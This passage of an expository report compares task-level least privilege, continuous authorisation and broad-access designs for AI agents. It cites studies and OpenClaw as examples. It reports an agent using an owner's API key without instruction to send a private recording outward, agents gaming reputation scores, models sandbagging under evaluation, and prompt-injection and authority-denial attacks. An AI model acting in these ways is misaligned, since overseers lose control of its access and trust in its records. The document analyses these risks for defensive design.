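Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the rules. An attacker might persuade a purchasing agent to prefer one permitted product over another, which requires no extra permission. A permitted call may also be wrong for reasons the rules don't cover. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) calls the guarantee genuine at the boundary it covers, but notes that the evidence supporting a permitted call may be out of date, as when a supplier has withdrawn the invoice an agent is about to pay.

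### How accurately can a program read a task?

Granting only the permissions each task needs depends on working out those permissions from the task description, which Noyan's September 2026 experiment tested. It used 600 synthetic tasks for six departments of a fictional company. Each task came with a list of the permissions it required, out of 15 such as reading a database or sending external email. An independent expert's labels agreed almost perfectly with these lists. Each permission had a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, and the 15 weights added up to 31 points. No agent carried out any of the tasks, so the experiment measured only the choice of permissions.

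Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, attempted the same 100 after seeing six examples. In the main comparison, RoBERTa granted at least one unnecessary permission on 23% of tasks and withheld at least one necessary permission on 21%. Haiku granted unnecessary permissions more often, on 42% of tasks, and withheld necessary ones less often, on 11%.

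Noyan also measured how much risk-weighted access each arrangement removed, compared with an agent that always holds all 15 permissions. Restricting agents to the permissions their department may use removed 27.9%. Adding RoBERTa, at a somewhat stricter setting, raised this to 84.4%. Few organisations give every agent every permission, so a fairer comparison is with agents that already have departmental limits. RoBERTa removed 78.3% of the access those limits left.

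These percentages count every permission removed, including the ones that tasks needed. A system that refused every permission would score 100%. The combined system withheld a necessary permission on 23% of tasks, and those tasks would have failed or waited for someone to grant more access.

On its own, RoBERTa left about 4.9 of the 31 points in place, and only about 0.5 of those came from unnecessary permissions. The rest came from access that the tasks required. A model that was better at identifying what each task needs could not remove that access, and an agent under an attacker's control could still misuse it.

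Before running the experiment, Noyan set a standard for using such a system in practice: fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a necessary permission, and precision, the share of granted permissions that were necessary, should average at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. Noyan argues that dividing permissions more finely would help more than improving the classifier. A single permission, to read databases, accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants, and it covered both harmless and sensitive data.

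### When there is no single minimum

Other tests have found the same two kinds of error. On AuthBench, a benchmark described in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), frontier models withheld access that tasks needed and granted access that tasks didn't need. Making such a system stricter reduces unnecessary grants but causes it to withhold necessary access more often. At Noyan's strictest setting, RoBERTa's precision rose to 0.94, but it withheld a necessary permission on 27% of tasks.

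Even knowing exactly what a task requires would not always settle which permissions to grant. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. Xu counted a set of permissions as minimal if it covered the task and no other sufficient set allowed only part of what it allowed. By this definition, about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks had more than one minimal set, each allowing something the others did not. Xu generated the tasks from the tables themselves, so the rates may differ for the work agents actually do.

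For example, an agent that needs to read a project's basic details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can use either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations, 144 of which change something. The other covers 565 operations, but only 61 of them change anything. The first is safer if the principal mainly fears disclosure, the second if the main fear is damage. The principle of least privilege gives no way to decide which risk matters more.

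Two minimal permissions for the same task can differ greatly in scope. To edit a message in Microsoft Teams, an agent could receive a minimal permission that covers 6 operations or another minimal permission that covers 265. When Xu asked six frontier models to choose from lists of minimal and larger grants, they picked a minimal one 99.0% of the time. But in 22.1% of decisions, they chose a grant that another option matched or beat on every measure of risk. A test that checks only whether the agent chose a minimal grant would miss this. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access and suggests that vendors add intermediate permissions.

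### When the plan changes midway

If nobody can predict every action a task will require, the system can grant a few permissions at the start and let the agent ask for more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a way to do this without asking a person each time. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can lease others within its authority ceiling. Each lease expires automatically and draws on a budget that refills over time. The agent can return a permission early to use less of the budget. If the budget runs out, the system withdraws every permission above the baseline.

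The price depends on what a permission allows and on what else the agent has held. In the proposal's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The system also forbids one combination of properties within a session: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate externally. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

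cost = total weight of borrowed permissions ÷ (1 − φ)

where φ is the fraction of the forbidden combination that the session already includes. With one of the three properties the weights count 1.5 times, and with two they count 3 times. The system refuses the third property at any price. Returning a permission does not reset φ, because the agent may remember what it read.

Suppose a programming agent has to repair a public project whose build is failing. Read access costs 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together cost 12. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, borrows write access for six more, and then returns both permissions, at a total cost of 81 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the outset would have cost 240 units, and the agent would have held write access more than three times as long. A fixed grant would have had to include write access from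 the beginning or leave the agent unable to make the repair.

These figures come from a simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. The full system does not yet exist, though some parts do. GitHub, a code-hosting service, can already issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only on named projects. The guarantees hold only if the agent can act solely through the system that issues permissions, which is hard to achieve when tools hold their own credentials. The budget limits how much access an agent holds and for how long, but it does not directly limit harm, since an agent can leak a file in seconds.

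The proposal also assumes that agents will respond to prices, and a separate experiment partly supports this assumption. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 544 tasks, each with six tools that could all do the job. Three were ordinary tools, such as a form for changing an employee's manager. The other three had far more authority than the task needed, such as a tool that wrote directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, but a second call would have succeeded.

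Labels showing each tool's privilege and cost helped most with Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese model. The share of tasks on which it used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Most of the improvement was delay, because the model often tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one anyway. Adding an instruction to prefer the least privilege worked better, raising the share of tasks the model completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. That still leaves almost half the tasks, so a system that labels its tools this way also has to enforce limits on their use.

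### When the step that reads the task is misled

An attacker who cannot get past the permission checks may try to influence which permissions are granted. For example, an employee might forward an email from a supposed vendor to the procurement agent and write "please handle this". The email asks the company to update the vendor's bank details and pay an overdue invoice. If the program that sets permissions treats the email as part of the task, it will grant the agent the right to edit bank details and make payments. The agent's actions will then pass every later check, because its permissions allow them.

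Noyan says the design's strongest assumption is that the task reader can be trusted, and acknowledges that the design will grant too many permissions if someone has tampered with the task description. All 600 tasks in the experiment were legitimate, so the results do not show how often this would happen. Progent likewise assumes that the user's original request is harmless.

Designers can keep untrusted text away from the decision about permissions for as long as possible. CapScope sets its limit before the agent has read anything in the repository. In Progent, a language model first decides whether the policy may need updating without seeing what the latest tool call returned, and reads the result only if the answer is yes. This works well for a request such as "summarise the open issues in this project", which makes clear what access the task needs. It helps less when a user says "please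 handle this" about an email, because only the email describes the task.

A fixed authority ceiling limits the damage when the task reader fails. If no procurement agent may ever edit bank details, the forged email cannot get the agent that right, whatever the task reader outputs. But a ceiling has to cover everything the agent might legitimately do in its role, so it tends to be loose. In Noyan's experiment, with only the departmental limits in place, an attacker who completely defeated the task reader could still have obtained 72.1% of the risk-weighted access.

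Noyan tried adding rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and contacting outside websites, because permissions that are harmless alone can be harmful together. With the task reader not working, the rules lowered three departments' ceilings by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Almost all of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the pair. Noyan therefore suggests applying the rules when an agent tries to use both permissions, which the experiment did not test.

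A principal who relies on task-level permissions has to trust the task reader, the credential service and the code that checks each call. Engineers can test the last two like other security software. The task reader is usually a language model, and a cleverly worded request can mislead it just as it can mislead the agent. But the task reader has a narrower job and needs no tools, so an attacker who fools it gains only the permissions it can grant.

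## The case for adjusting access continuously as evidence and risk change

Task-level permissions depend on the request and take little account of what has changed since the principal began using the agent. The agent would receive the same permissions for the same task even if the developer had replaced the model or the agent was working in untested conditions. *Continuous authorisation* means rechecking an agent's right to act while it works, instead of once at the start. Its supporters argue that trust is a matter of degree and can lapse, so access should expand with good evidence and contract when that evidence stops applying or the risk rises.

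Under this approach, a procurement agent might pay a $4,200 invoice on its own on Monday but need a person's approval for an identical one on Tuesday, because its developer updated the model overnight. The principal can grant some access before anyone has proved the agent trustworthy, but has to keep judging how much access the evidence justifies.

### Usage control and risk-adaptive access

The idea of adjusting access continuously comes from research on human users. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) points out that classic access control checks a user's rights before granting access, which then continues "without any further checks". Park and Sandhu proposed *usage control*, in which a system can also check the user's rights and obligations, and conditions in the surrounding system, during use. Using a resource can also change the facts that the next decision depends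 on. For example, buying an e-book reduces the buyer's balance, which may rule out buying another.

*Risk-adaptive access control* explicitly compared risk with need. McGraw (2009), of the US National Security Agency, presented the idea when military systems generally refused classified information to anyone without the right clearance. *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a paper on the model, observes that commanders in the field regularly share such information anyway when an operation depends on it. In the proposed system, software estimates the risk of each request from the trustworthiness of the people, the security of their equipment and the threats around them. If the risk exceeds the limit set by policy, the software checks whether the policy allows operational need to override that limit. Troops under heavy fire might then receive information the system would normally refuse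 them.

Risk-adaptive control can therefore loosen access as well as tighten it. The paper also says that engineers still had to develop "meaningful and consistent risk calculations", and gives 2016 as the earliest expected date for full implementation. Proposals for AI agents face the same difficulty in calculating risk.

### From evidence to authority

Shajari's Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization is the most detailed version considered here of continuous authorisation for agents. Many existing systems recheck an agent's identity, its circumstances or the policy that governs it. Shajari argues that they do not explicitly track which evidence justifies the agent's current authority, so they may not detect when that justification is lost.

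The system starts with individual pieces of evidence, such as test results, security checks and reports from monitoring software. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if it meets two conditions:

e counts at time t if Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Here Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, including its model, tools, memory and operating conditions. Evidence is valid if, for example, it is authentic and has not expired. It is applicable if the current state matches the conditions the evidence assumes. Suppose an organisation tests a trading agent in a calm market, and prices then become volatile. The test report is still valid, but it is no longer applicable because it doesn't show how the agent will perform in the new conditions. The system can reduce the agent's authority without concluding that anything is wrong with the agent.

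Evidence that meets both conditions can support *claims*, such as the claim that the agent trades safely without supervision. The principal's policy then determines how much authority those claims justify:

effective authority = F(authority ceiling, state, evidence, claims, policy)

effective authority ≤ authority ceiling

F is the procedure that combines these inputs, and ≤ means "no more permissive in any respect". The agent's authority cannot exceed the ceiling, however good the evidence, and only the principal or another authorised person can change the ceiling.

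An agent's authority in this system has many dimensions, including the actions it may take, the amounts it may spend, the environments it may work in, and whether a person has to approve its actions. A single change can widen one dimension and narrow another, for example by raising the spending limit while adding an approval step. In that case, neither the old authority nor the new one is greater in every dimension.

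The system keeps a map of dependencies so that it doesn't have to recalculate everything after every change. If the market becomes more volatile, for example, the system uses the map to find the evidence that assumed lower volatility, the claims resting on that evidence and the permissions resting on those claims, and re-evaluates only these. The map includes only dependencies that somebody has recorded, and Shajari does not claim to have a general way of finding missing ones.

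The same reasoning applies to agents that learn while they work. An agent may become more capable by rewriting its memory or acquiring a new skill, but an evaluation of the earlier version may not apply to the new one. The agent therefore does not automatically keep its old authority, and its added capability does not entitle it to more. Depending on the policy, a trading agent might continue to analyse shares but need a person to approve its live trades until someone has evaluated the new version.

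### An order approved under version 41

An agent's authority can change between the approval of an action and the moment it takes effect. Shajari handles this with a version number, called the authority epoch, which goes up by one whenever the agent's effective authority changes in any direction. Each approved action carries the version under which the system approved it. Just before the action takes effect, a checkpoint compares the two numbers:

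refuse the action if its version ≠ the current version

In Shajari's example, the system approves a trading agent's order under version 41 and puts it in a queue. Before another program submits the order, the system cuts the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, and the version becomes 42. The checkpoint rejects the order because it carries version 41, whereas a program that treated everything in the queue as approved would still send it. If the policy allows another attempt, the order must go through the whole approval process again under version 42.

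Suppose the order is for $8,000 and the limit has fallen from $10,000 to $1,000. The system will refuse the order again on the second attempt. It would also have stopped a $600 order with the old version number at the checkpoint, but could then approve it under version 42. Using one version number for all of an agent's authority is simple, but any change forces the system to reconsider every pending action, even those it does not affect.

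In this example, the evidence became weaker and the policy already specified a lower limit for weaker evidence, so the limit fell without anyone editing the policy. A system that cancelled approvals only when an administrator changed the rules would have let the order through. Shajari cites a similar case from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, in which a procurement agent gets approval for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent completes the purchase with the old approval.

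An approval can also become outdated while the agent's general authority stays the same. For example, a compliance officer might clear an $8,000 order and then withdraw the clearance, even though the agent is still allowed to place orders of up to $10,000. Shajari proposes a separate version number for such cases, but the prototype does not include it.

An agent's authority may still change in the short gap between the final check and the action, such as after the system checks an order but before an outside broker accepts it. To close this gap, the broker would have to check the version number as part of accepting the order. Once the broker has irrevocably accepted the order, a new version number cannot undo it.

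### What the trading tests showed

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program and connected it to a simulated broker. In the main tests, Shajari changed one thing at a time and recorded how the system responded.

| Change or request | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent requests a permitted share order, an options order and an undeclared type of trade | The system allows the share order and refuses the other two |
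| A different model replaces the one that earlier evidence covered | The system reduces the agent's authority |
| The market moves outside the tested conditions and later returns to them | The system cuts the order limit from $10,000 to $1,000 and stops live trading, then restores the earlier authority |
| Two principals with different policies face the same change in evidence | One policy allows orders of up to $1,000 with no live trading; the other allows live orders of up to $5,000 |
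| Someone changes the colour theme of a dashboard | Authority and version number stay the same |
| The agent presents an order approved under version 1 after the system has moved to version 2 | The checkpoint refuses the order before it reaches the broker |

In the market test, the agent's ceiling stayed at $30,000, and its model, tools and credentials did not change. The system reduced the agent's authority only because the evidence no longer applied. Recalculating an agent's authority is also fast, taking less than four millionths of a second in a separate speed test that did not use the trading setup and left out network delays.

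These results show that the program follows its design, but not that the design prevents harm, because Shajari wrote the framework, the prototype and the tests, and supplied each change to the system directly. In practice, a monitor would have to notice the market change first, and the agent would keep its old authority until then. The tests also did not compare the system with a well-built alternative, such as permissions that expire quickly combined with rules that cancel them after specified events.

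The tests showed agents losing and regaining authority, but not gradually earning more than they started with. They did not cover agents that learn while they work or the detection of bad behaviour. Shajari has patent applications pending in this area, and nobody independent of the project has validated the framework.

### Risk-adaptive permissions and automatic revocation

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies similar ideas to networks in which agents pass work to other agents and to people. It proposes a framework, without experiments, in which an agent's access would depend on the stakes of the task and on what others know about the agent.

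Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent could hold standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse. It would qualify through verifiable attributes, such as membership of an organisation, a current safety certificate or a reputation score above a threshold. In healthcare, critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings, it would receive just-in-time credentials, with a person's approval where appropriate. The proposal allows some standing access that a strict application of least privilege would rule out, to avoid slowing down low-risk work.

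Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent keep its permissions only while it maintains the required level of trust. Automatic *circuit breakers* would cancel its active credentials if its reputation suddenly fell or monitoring software flagged suspicious behaviour. The cancellation would extend along the whole chain of delegation. For example, if a procurement agent had given a sub-agent access to its invoices, a circuit breaker triggered by the procurement agent would also end the sub-agent's access.

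The response to a failure would depend on whether its effects could be reversed. If an agent drafted a bad report, the system could automatically give the task to another agent. If an agent began to behave strangely while changing the settings of a power station, the system should stop it or call in a person.

Automatic responses can also cause problems. One failure might trigger a wave of reassignments, or a task might pass back and forth between two barely qualified agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest waiting periods, slower changes to reputation scores and rising fees for repeated reassignment. Shajari suggests agents should generally lose authority faster than they gain it. A system could also require stronger evidence to restore a permission than to keep it, so that an agent near the threshold does not repeatedly lose and regain access.

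### Graduated autonomy and trust scores

*Graduated autonomy* means giving an agent more independence in steps while people continue to oversee it. This approach fits the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, which recommend deploying agents in phases and using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend an agent's access and when to reduce it after a failure. They also recommend trust scores that fall when an agent behaves abnormally, and rules that automatically restrict its permissions when something unexpected happens. Agents should never be able to change their own privileges.

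Shajari compares the process to the way a new employee takes on responsibility. A trading agent might begin with simulated money, then run alongside the real system without placing orders, then make small trades with a person's approval, and finally make them alone. The agent may ask for more authority but does not judge whether it has earned it. The evidence should come from sources the agent does not control, such as protected logs, tests it has not seen and human reviewers. Any change that would allow even one new kind of request would have to meet the policy's conditions for promotion, even if it also narrowed the agent's other permissions.

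Tomašev and colleagues distinguish an agent's reputation, which is a public, verifiable history of its reliability, from trust, which is a principal's own judgement about a particular use of the agent. An agent with an excellent reputation may therefore still fail to qualify for a high-stakes task. Less trusted agents would have limits on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with a strong reputation would work with little intervention.

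The paper describes several ways to record an agent's reputation. A tamper-proof ledger could list each task the agent completed, the resources it used, and whether it met its deadlines and other constraints. Other organisations could issue signed credentials for specific skills, such as translating legal documents. Reviewers could also score how the agent works, including how clearly it explains its reasoning, but an agent could score well with explanations that are clear and inaccurate.

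A single trust score also hides differences that matter for access. Shajari argues that authority should expand separately in each area. A trading agent might qualify to trade small amounts of common shares but not to borrow money, trade derivatives or transfer funds. Evidence that it analyses companies well does not show that it can safely place orders without supervision.

If a principal monitors an agent less as trust grows, it collects less evidence about the agent just as wider access allows the agent to do more damage. The principal can avoid this by giving a trusted agent more freedom while monitoring it as closely as before, but this gives up some of the savings that Tomašev and colleagues expect from trust.

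### The effect of a wrong estimate

A cap on losses helps even when p is unknown, but a system that adjusts access to the risk also depends on its estimate of p. Suppose the probability p that an action causes a serious loss is 0.001, or 1 in 1,000, and the loss L would be $500,000. The expected loss per action is

p × L = 0.001 × $500,000 = $500

If the principal caps each action at $20,000, the expected loss falls to

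0.001 × $20,000 = $20

Now suppose the estimate of p is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

| True value of p | Expected loss per action without a cap | Expected loss per action with a $20,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | $5 | $0.20 |
| 0.001 (the estimate) | $500 | $20 |
| 0.1 | $50,000 | $2,000 |

The cap reduces the expected loss by the same proportion in every row. But if p is really 0.1, the expected loss is still 100 times what the principal planned for, even with the cap. Over 1,000 such actions, the expected total loss would be $2 million.

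The error does more damage if the system uses its estimate of p to set the cap. Suppose the principal wants to keep the expected loss at $20 per action. The cap should then be

cap = $20 ÷ p

With the original estimate of 0.001, the formula gives a cap of $20,000. If the true probability is 0.1, the cap should have been $200. If a run of good results lowers the estimate of p to 0.00001, the formula gives a cap of $2 million, which is more than the agent could lose in a single action, so the cap has no effect.

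A fixed ceiling limits how far a mistaken estimate can raise the agent's cap. If the principal decides in advance that no action may put more than $50,000 at risk, a mistaken estimate can raise the cap to $50,000 but no higher. The principal can base the ceiling on the largest loss it could bear, which does not require estimating p. The system then adjusts the agent's access only below the ceiling.

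### Can a risk score measure what nobody can verify?

Critics can object that continuous authorisation depends on measuring an agent's trustworthiness, which nobody knows how to do. If no test can establish how an agent will use its access, a score that combines many tests may only give a false impression of precision. The principal might then grant more access than it would have without the score.

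Supporters can reply that a system can respond to evidence without estimating p. Shajari's system checks more specific facts, such as whether the current model is the one tested and whether the market is within the tested range. These questions often have clear answers, but somebody still has to decide how much authority a successful test justifies. In Shajari's tests, two policies produced limits of $1,000 and $5,000 from the same evidence, and the system could not show which limit was right.

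The objection is also weaker when a system uses evidence to reduce access. If a false alarm temporarily cuts a purchasing agent's limit, some payments will be late, whereas raising the limit on false reassurance may lose the organisation money it cannot recover. A cautious principal can therefore restrict an agent on weak evidence but require strong evidence before giving it more access.

Continuous checking can also correct some bad estimates. If p is really 0.1, the agent will cause a loss about once in every ten actions. The principal could lose the capped $20,000, notice the failure and reduce the agent's access long before the thousandth action. This works only if the loss is visible and the agent acts slowly enough for the system to respond. An agent that quietly leaks data, or takes 1,000 actions in the time needed to detect one failure, may do most of its damage before its access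 is reduced.

### Good records earned with narrow access

A good record may not predict what an agent will do with more access, because wider access changes the situation. An agent that trades well with simulated money has not dealt with a failed connection to a broker or with its own orders moving the market price. An attacker who ignores an agent limited to $1,000 may target it once the limit reaches $100,000.

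The agent may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced models recognised that they were being evaluated, or deliberately performed below their ability. Shajari acknowledges that evidence can therefore be genuine, up to date and gathered under the right conditions, yet still be too favourable. The system cannot represent this, though Shajari suggests that a later version could add a third condition, that the evidence represents how the agent behaves in real use.

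The usual reply is to expand access in small steps and gather new evidence at each one. If each step doubles an agent's order limit, its first order after an increase can lose at most twice what an order could have lost before. The principal also learns how the agent behaves with real money at each level, which simulation cannot show.

Raising access in small steps helps much less if the agent, or an attacker controlling it, behaves perfectly until it reaches the highest level and only then misuses its access. The loss it could cause would then be limited by the maximum access allowed, however many steps led there. A principal should therefore set that maximum on the assumption that even an agent with a perfect record might fail at that level.

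### Gaming the score

An agent, or the company that runs it, can raise the agent's score without making the agent more reliable. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an agent that accepts only simple, low-risk tasks. After 10,000 successful calendar bookings, it might have a better record than an agent that has handled 50 difficult payments, though the bookings provide almost no evidence about whether it can make payments safely.

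Credentials for specific skills reduce this problem, because success at managing calendars would not count towards permission to pay suppliers. But they are only as reliable as the organisations that issue them, and an agent can still choose the easiest tasks within a category. Principals could give difficult tasks more weight, or test the agent on tasks it did not choose.

Scores can also fall unfairly. An agent might carry out a malicious instruction from its user and receive the blame, so Tomašev and colleagues want auditors to distinguish bad instructions from bad performance. An attacker might also lower a score on purpose. Shajari describes an *authority-denial attack*, in which someone creates signs of trouble so that the system repeatedly restricts an agent and cancels its pending actions. A criminal could use this to disable a company's security agent shortly before breaking in.

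Shajari proposes that the system respond according to the strength of the evidence. If a cryptographic check shows that someone has altered the agent's software, the system should restrict the agent at once. If the agent has only made some unusual requests, the system could look for confirmation from another source first. But waiting lets a compromised agent keep its access for longer. A principal therefore has to choose between more false alarms and slower responses to real attacks, and the right balance depends on whether an interruption or a misuse of access would do more harm.

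## The case for broad access backed by accountability and recovery

Task-level permissions and continuous authorisation both restrict an agent before it has done anything wrong. Some developers and users would rather grant broad access from the start and deal with failures afterwards. They argue that an agent is most valuable when it does work nobody specified step by step, and that tight limits remove much of this value. People can reverse many of an agent's mistakes. Societies also give employees, contractors and companies wide discretion, although some will cause harm, and rely on records and legal liability to put things right.

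### OpenClaw and the voice message

The best-known agent of this kind is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by Peter Steinberger. Goldman (2026) says it gives a chatbot the tools and autonomy to act directly on the user's computer, for example by sending emails or ordering concert tickets. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that people have adopted it rapidly since its release in November 2025.

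OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, and the user talks to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how its parts fit together. A central program, the gateway, receives messages from these apps and passes them to the software that runs the model. Tools let the agent open files, use a web browser and send messages. Users can also install *skills*, add-ons that other people may have written. Stored sessions let the agent carry information from one conversation to another. A user might ask for a to-do list drawn from recent conversations, and the agent might then schedule the meetings and send the follow-up messages itself.

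In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger gives an example of an agent doing work that nobody had specified. On a trip to Marrakesh, he was using an early version of OpenClaw that he had built to handle only text and images. Without thinking, he sent it a voice message about a restaurant, and it replied. When he asked how, the agent explained that the file had no extension, so it had identified the audio format from the first bytes and converted the file with a program already on the computer. It had no transcription software, so it had found Steinberger's key for OpenAI's services and sent the recording there.

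An agent with permissions only for text and images would have failed at this task. Nobody could have listed the necessary permissions in advance, because nobody expected the task. But the agent also used a credential nobody had told it to use and sent a private recording to another company. Steinberger was delighted, though an employer might have treated the same steps as a security incident.

Steinberger compares working with agents to managing people. When he ran a software company, he had to accept that employees would not write code the way he would. Watching them closely would have made them resent him and slowed the work. He also says OpenClaw is not much different from a coding agent with its permission checks turned off. Every engineer he knows runs coding agents that way, he says, because nothing gets done otherwise.

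### How large are the benefits?

The figures for OpenClaw mostly measure popularity and activity. When Steinberger gave the interview, more than 180,000 GitHub users had starred the project, which is roughly like bookmarking it. He made about 6,600 recorded code changes in January 2026, with four to ten agents working at once. In a separate project, he gave Codex a one-line request to rewrite part of a program in another programming language. Codex finished in about six hours, and he had to correct one detail. His automated attempts to convert the same code four or five months earlier had all failed.

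None of this evidence compares the same agent with broad and narrow access. Codex's rewrite is impressive, but it required access to only one project's code, so a task-level permission would have been enough. OpenClaw's developers do report that restricting what the agent could do by default took some features away from users, including people whose setup on a single home computer had been fine before.

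Experiments on narrow permissions give better evidence, but the results are mixed. Noyan's system often withheld permissions that tasks needed, whereas Progent's rules made little difference to agents' legitimate work. Researchers write benchmark tasks in advance, so these tests probably include few surprises like the voice message. The case for broad access depends on how much of an agent's value comes from handling such surprises, which nobody appears to have measured.

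### What OpenClaw's developers recommend

Even OpenClaw's developers do not argue for unlimited access. In a post about their security plans, they accept that people are right to worry about its power, but add that "Powerful does not have to mean blind, unbounded, or impossible to audit." In their *Security* documentation, they warn that no "perfectly secure" setup exists and advise users to start with the smallest access that works and to decide deliberately who can talk to the agent, where it may act and what it can access.

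In *State of the Claw*, Steinberger accepts that the capabilities that make an agent valuable also make it risky. The main danger is combining private data, untrusted text and outside communication. Parkinson and colleagues' budget system forbids this combination, but an assistant that answers email needs all three. Steinberger would allow the combination and restrict who can give the agent instructions. A personal agent should take instructions only from its owner, an agent in a group chat should run in a sandbox, and a team's agent should have access only to information the whole team may see. He has also raised the idea of letting an agent's privileges grow as it earns trust, which is close to continuous authorisation.

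He also puts some faith in better models. He ran his own agent in a public chat room, at first with no protection except an instruction to listen only to him. People tried to make it reveal a private file that describes its personality, and he says they failed. He considers prompt injection unsolved but says that recent models are much harder to fool, and he warns users against small, cheap ones. His interviewer, Lex Fridman, suggested that as models improved, attacks would become harder but successful ones would do more damage, and Steinberger agreed. If so, better models do not necessarily make broad access safer. For example, if harm became a tenth as likely but twenty times as large, the expected harm would double.

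These recommendations work only if users follow them. In the project's first five months, Steinberger received 1,142 reports of security flaws, 99 of them marked critical. He argues that the severity scores exaggerate the danger, because some of the flaws matter only in configurations that the documentation advises against or that hardly anyone uses. But he also recalls newcomers asking him what a terminal was. He told them they should not be using OpenClaw, and they installed it anyway.

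### Delegation in the law of agency

The law of agency, which is much older than software, is the legal model for giving someone wide discretion. Winston Ma, who teaches at NYU School of Law, explains in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) that a principal authorises an agent to pursue a goal by the agent's own means and judgement, within an agreed scope, and the agent's acts bind the principal. If a gallery sends a buyer to an auction with a limit of $50,000 and the buyer wins a painting at $40,000, the gallery has to pay for it, even if the director dislikes the painting.

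Ma argues that OpenClaw fits this pattern closely. The user sets a goal, the software chooses the method, and the emails and transactions go out in the user's name. Ma cites no court ruling that adopts this analogy, but it explains why supporters of broad access do not think they need to verify an agent first. The gallery does not have to prove that its buyer is trustworthy, but if there is a dispute, a court has to establish who acted, on whose behalf and within what authority, and someone has to be able to pay.

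For AI agents, accountability and recovery require a separate identity for each agent, a traceable link from the agent to a responsible person, records that nobody can quietly alter, a way to restore what the agent damages, and someone to compensate the victims. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a case in which most of these are missing. A company in a hurry connects a purchasing agent to an existing shared account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors discover that the agent has awarded contracts without competition, renewed others at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details during a "fix" to the data. No named person is responsible for the agent, and the only evidence is chat records, pieces of prompts and tool logs, which do not clearly establish what happened.

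### From the user to the log

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, explains that when people share their passwords with agents, access systems can no longer reliably establish who is making a request. The post calls for each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. This supports *non-repudiation*, meaning that nobody can credibly deny an action they authorised.

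Developers can already build much of this with *delegated authorisation*, in which a user gives a program limited access without handing over a password. The most common standard for it is OAuth 2.0. Suppose that Dana, a purchasing manager at an invented company, wants an agent to pay suppliers:

1. **User.** Dana signs in to the company's authorisation server, the program that issues access tokens, and allows the agent to pay invoices of up to $5,000.
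2. **Token.** The server creates a digitally signed token that names Dana as the person granting the authority and the agent as the one using it. The token also states what it permits, which service may accept it and when it expires.
3. **Agent.** The agent sends the token to the payment service with a request to pay a $4,200 invoice. With an extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, it must also prove that it holds a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it.
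4. **Service.** The payment service checks the token's signature, expiry time and limits, and then makes or refuses the payment.
5. **Log.** The service records the request, the time, the result and both identities.

If the payment turns out to be wrong, an investigator can trace it from the log to the agent and from the agent to Dana. If the agent had used Dana's password, the log would show that Dana had made the payment. If it had used a shared key, the log would show only that someone with the key had done so.

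Newer standards add detail to the token. NIST's post mentions Rich Authorization Requests, which could replace a general permission to make payments with permission to pay $4,200 to one supplier. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, also proposes tying an agent's short-lived identity to facts that a service can verify, such as a digital signature of the agent's current code and model. The service would check these facts at every critical operation. It could then detect if somebody had replaced the model, and the log would record which version had acted.

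Chains of agents are harder to handle. The NHI Management Group, which specialises in machine and software identities, notes that OAuth's usual pattern covers one party acting for another but does not fully cover a case in which agent A delegates to agent B, which then calls agent C. By the time C acts, the record of who authorised what may be incomplete. Transaction Tokens, another developing standard, are designed to carry that record along the whole chain and reduce the authority at each handover. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that a single agent may also work for several people within one task. If an agent combines three managers' requests into one order, the token has to show how much of the order each manager authorised.

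Specialists agree that this work is unfinished. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for digital identity, told NIST that people and agents expect finer-grained results than existing identity systems can deliver. A white paper from Stanford's Loyal Agents project, with South as lead editor, sets out a framework for delegation that services can authenticate, authorise and audit, but leaves open long-term questions about highly autonomous agents.

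OpenClaw can run in a way that bypasses much of this. TechNode Global reports that OpenClaw's documentation describes a *personal mode*, in which the agent uses its owner's credentials, and a *delegate mode*, which has a more formal boundary for organisations. Personal mode is convenient because the agent can immediately use whatever its owner can. But an outside service may then be unable to distinguish the agent from its owner, so this easier way to grant broad access leaves a weaker record of who did what.

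### NIST's position

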